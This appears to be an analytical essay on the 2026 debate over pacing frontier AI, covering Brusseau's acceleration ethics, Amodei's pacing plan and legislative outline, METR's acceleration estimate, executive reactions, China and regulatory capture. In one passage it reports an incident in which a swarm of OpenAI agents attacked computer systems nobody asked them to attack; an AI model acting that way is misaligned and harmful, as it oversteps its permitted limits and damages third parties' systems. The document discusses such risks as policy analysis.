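Some philosophers want ethics to speed AI up. In *Acceleration AI Ethics, the Debate between Innovation and Safety*, Brusseau argues that conventional AI ethics is self-defeating because more of it means less AI to be ethical about. He compares the release of two image generators. OpenAI at first limited DALL·E to 400 users so that its staff could review the pictures, while Stability AI let anyone use Stable Diffusion without giving a name.

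Brusseau takes Stability's side on five points. He treats uncertainty about a technology's effects as a reason to go ahead. He values innovation in itself, so he thinks people who want to stop a project must justify stopping it. He wants to solve the problems AI causes with more AI, sooner. He would let users set the limits through what they create, and he wants ethicists to work alongside engineers instead of issuing rules from outside.

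His case is most persuasive when people can find a remedy only after a technology is in use. Stability offered $200,000 for the best open-source deepfake detector, and MIT students developed a way to alter a photo's pixels so that AI tools cannot easily manipulate it. In Gans's model, early use is also better when people can learn about a harm only through use and can reverse their decision.

However, other people suffer the harm while engineers look for the remedy. By the time xAI restricted Grok's image editing, users had made sexualized pictures of real women and children. Brusseau concedes that a prize may not produce a working detector, but calls this an empirical question, not an ethical one. That is hard to accept, because the case for "more, faster" depends on the remedies arriving and working. Acceleration ethics also reconciles ethics with speed partly by definition, since it counts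 innovation itself as an ethical good.

### Building protective technology first

Other people care more about the order of inventions than about overall speed. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related argument in 2023 for favoring defensive technology. For example, if software that repairs security flaws spreads before software that exploits them, the two do much less damage than they would in the opposite order. People can support this approach without agreeing on how fast AI as a whole should advance.

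A model that helps defenders can often help attackers too. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, with its models doing much of the searching. But a criminal could use the same models to search other people's systems. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed that unreleased Claude models had discovered a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

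With such models, developers can still control who gets access first, for example by giving a model to people who repair software before everyone else. Anthropic applies the same idea internally. Its staff may use a new model for safety and security work immediately, but must wait 14 days before using it for capability research.

### How Amodei changed his view

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he saw little point in slowing AI in 2023 because it was never clear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

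Amodei moved toward stronger measures in the first half of 2026. In a June essay, he described his earlier proposals, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, as inadequate but all that had seemed possible. He now thought the evidence of AI's risks was undeniable, citing Claude Mythos Preview's ability to threaten banks and critical infrastructure. The essay called for government power to stop dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

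On September 12 Amodei argued for pacing, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

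He also answered his old question. Researchers can now learn a great deal from current models about how alignment succeeds and fails, he wrote, so if slowing gained them even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used the time well, they could greatly reduce the risk.

His argument about 2023 is stronger for alignment research than for institutions. Governments and companies did not need advanced models to train auditors, agree on how to report incidents or write laws. Some of the measures in his own 2026 plan are of this kind. The plan has three steps:

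- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this coordination raises legal problems, so they need government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking whether the other side complies.

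On November 30, Amodei followed this with an outline for US legislation. Companies would have to assess a model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and the government could block its release or internal use. The law would require evaluators inside each company. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future models. The government could also block training or use of a model above certain levels of capability if safety and security had not improved to match. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits.

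Mowshowitz supports letting states and courts keep these powers, but he disputes the premise that good choices by developers can make the risks "very small". In his view, Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If careful engineering and moderate caution are not enough for superintelligence, an extra year or two may not be enough either.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR examined Amodei's claim about faster progress at his company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

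Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that means it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI.

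Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low. The link between benchmark scores and harder, less clearly defined work is also uncertain. Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster.

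Even so, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The estimate also helps show how much Amodei is asking for. An advance that takes one year at double speed would take two at the old speed, so Anthropic and its rivals would have to give up the whole acceleration to gain one extra year before that advance.

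Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Amodei published his September essay while METR was still working inside his company. His critics can call this hypocrisy, but the racing models also predict it, since a company can want everyone to slow down and still gain by speeding up until that happens.

### Executives for and against

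*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's September essay. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects the executives' responses. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that pacing would be worth the significant costs of safety measures. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work. Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

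In November, Altman and his cofounder Greg Brockman went further and proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, VandeHei and Allen report. Companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia oppose a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg argues that each company can set its own pace and already has an incentive to train its models safely, because it faces "significant liability" if they cause harm. Huang says market forces are enough and that innovation and safety can advance together. This is the commercial claim from the first section, used as an argument against new rules.

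Their argument works for faults that customers notice, but poorly for harm to third parties. Letting each company set its own pace also avoids imposing one pace on very different products. Liability can help third parties, but it deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, its victims cannot recover the other $9 trillion, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to sue. Amodei therefore wants regulation as well as liability. Huang has a commercial interest in fast development because Nvidia sells the chips.

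### The fear of losing to China

President Trump rejected a slowdown because he thinks China would catch up. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". The worry is serious because if American companies slowed down alone, a Chinese company might build the most powerful systems first, with safeguards that Americans could not inspect and under a government they do not trust.

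Amodei shares much of this worry. He writes that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and Anthropic has argued that democracies must keep their lead in computing power through export controls on chips. He thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. But he also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, while he hopes to gain a year or two of extra time. If China kept its present pace, a 12-month delay would use up the whole lead. To gain two years and stay ahead, the United States would also have to slow China down, through export controls or an agreement.

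An agreement between the US and China would require trust, and neither government has shown much. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering". John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that one side will slow down only if it believes the other will too. Since then, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

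In his remark, Trump also assumes that the winner controls what it has built. If the danger is a system that nobody controls, winning does not protect a country, and fear of losing makes both countries less careful.

### Critics who see regulatory capture

David Sacks, who cochairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argues that large companies can afford audits and risk assessments but startups cannot.

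If an audit costs $20 million, a company with $50 billion in yearly sales spends 0.04 percent of its sales on it, while a startup with $50 million in sales spends 40 percent. The startup may give up, leaving the large company with one fewer competitor. A waiting period instead mainly hurts the company with the best unreleased model, because that company loses the most help with its research.

According to Parekh, Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier. That would exempt the small custom models Sacks is worried about. But safety advocates have long pointed out that people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards, so an exemption may leave a real danger unregulated. Covering those models would protect more people but also impose the burden Sacks describes.

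Some people who fear regulatory capture still want regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supports deliberate pacing but says that a handful of organizations must not control it. Their concern applies to the details of several plans. Hassabis, for instance, has proposed a standards body that the industry would probably have to fund, because testing requires expensive computing and staff. That funding could give companies influence over the people who judge their models.

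### A pause and an international deal

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, considers Amodei's plan too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligence. The American lead is shorter than that, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary.

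Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The US government would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race whatever the Americans offered, American companies would resume work, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while the government looked for ways to slow China.

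The proposal fits the size of the problem as Lifland sees it, and it does not depend on companies' goodwill. Its weakness is that the United States would give up part of its lead before getting anything in return, and China could draw out the talks while its own companies caught up. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

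Lifland also prefers a different rule, a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Amodei would have officials block a model when safety has not kept up with capability. That requires them to judge how safe the model is, which the science of risk assessment does not yet allow them to do without disputes.

A reader of StanislavKrym's forum post explained why Anthropic might ask for a general slowdown but refuse to stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first, and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 points if Anthropic were otherwise certain to come first. If its chance of coming first is only one in three, staying in the race raises the chance of a good outcome from 60 to about 67 percent. That advantage disappears if Anthropic's presence also makes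 everyone hurry, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by seven points whoever wins.

### What companies and their employees have done

Employees organized before their chief executives did. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down, such as ways to check what other companies are doing, rather than an immediate halt. By November, according to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful models, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

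Governments have done less. The White House Accord is voluntary. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

Anthropic has taken several steps on its own. The training delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, is meant to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted it and the company would wait longer if necessary. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and it is much shorter than the wait he wants the law to require. Parekh says Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse. The company has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.

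Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the training delay might be safetywashing. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily check this. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

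### Why a six-week delay may count for so little

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group used a forecasting model to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. The median estimate was 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Both can be right, since a delay can erase much of one company's lead but hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

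The estimate is small because Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research. During such a delay, researchers can keep improving their methods with the help of existing models and use the idle chips for other experiments. When the training run starts, they can apply what they have learned.

The company loses mostly the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers. In an invented example, research advances by 1 unit a day with the current model and would advance by 1.05 units a day with the next one. If the next model comes 42 days late, the company loses 42 × 0.05 = 2.1 units, or two days of work at the new speed. If the next model would make research 50 percent faster, the loss is 21 units, or 14 days of work at the new speed. The company would fall a full six weeks behind only if all research stopped for six weeks.

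A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. It also bars researchers from using the best model while AI is doing a growing share of their work. The table shows the median delays that Lifland's group forecast if companies continued to follow such a rule after AI research was fully automated.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
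|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These forecasts are very uncertain, and they cover only timing, while Anthropic delayed training mainly to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. If six weeks of security work prevents a theft, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive just as soon.

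The 2-to-3-day figure also leaves out the staff Anthropic is moving from capability research to safety. Moving them could slow the company more than the training delay does, because it takes people off research that otherwise continues during the six weeks. The effect depends on how much of that research AI can do without them.
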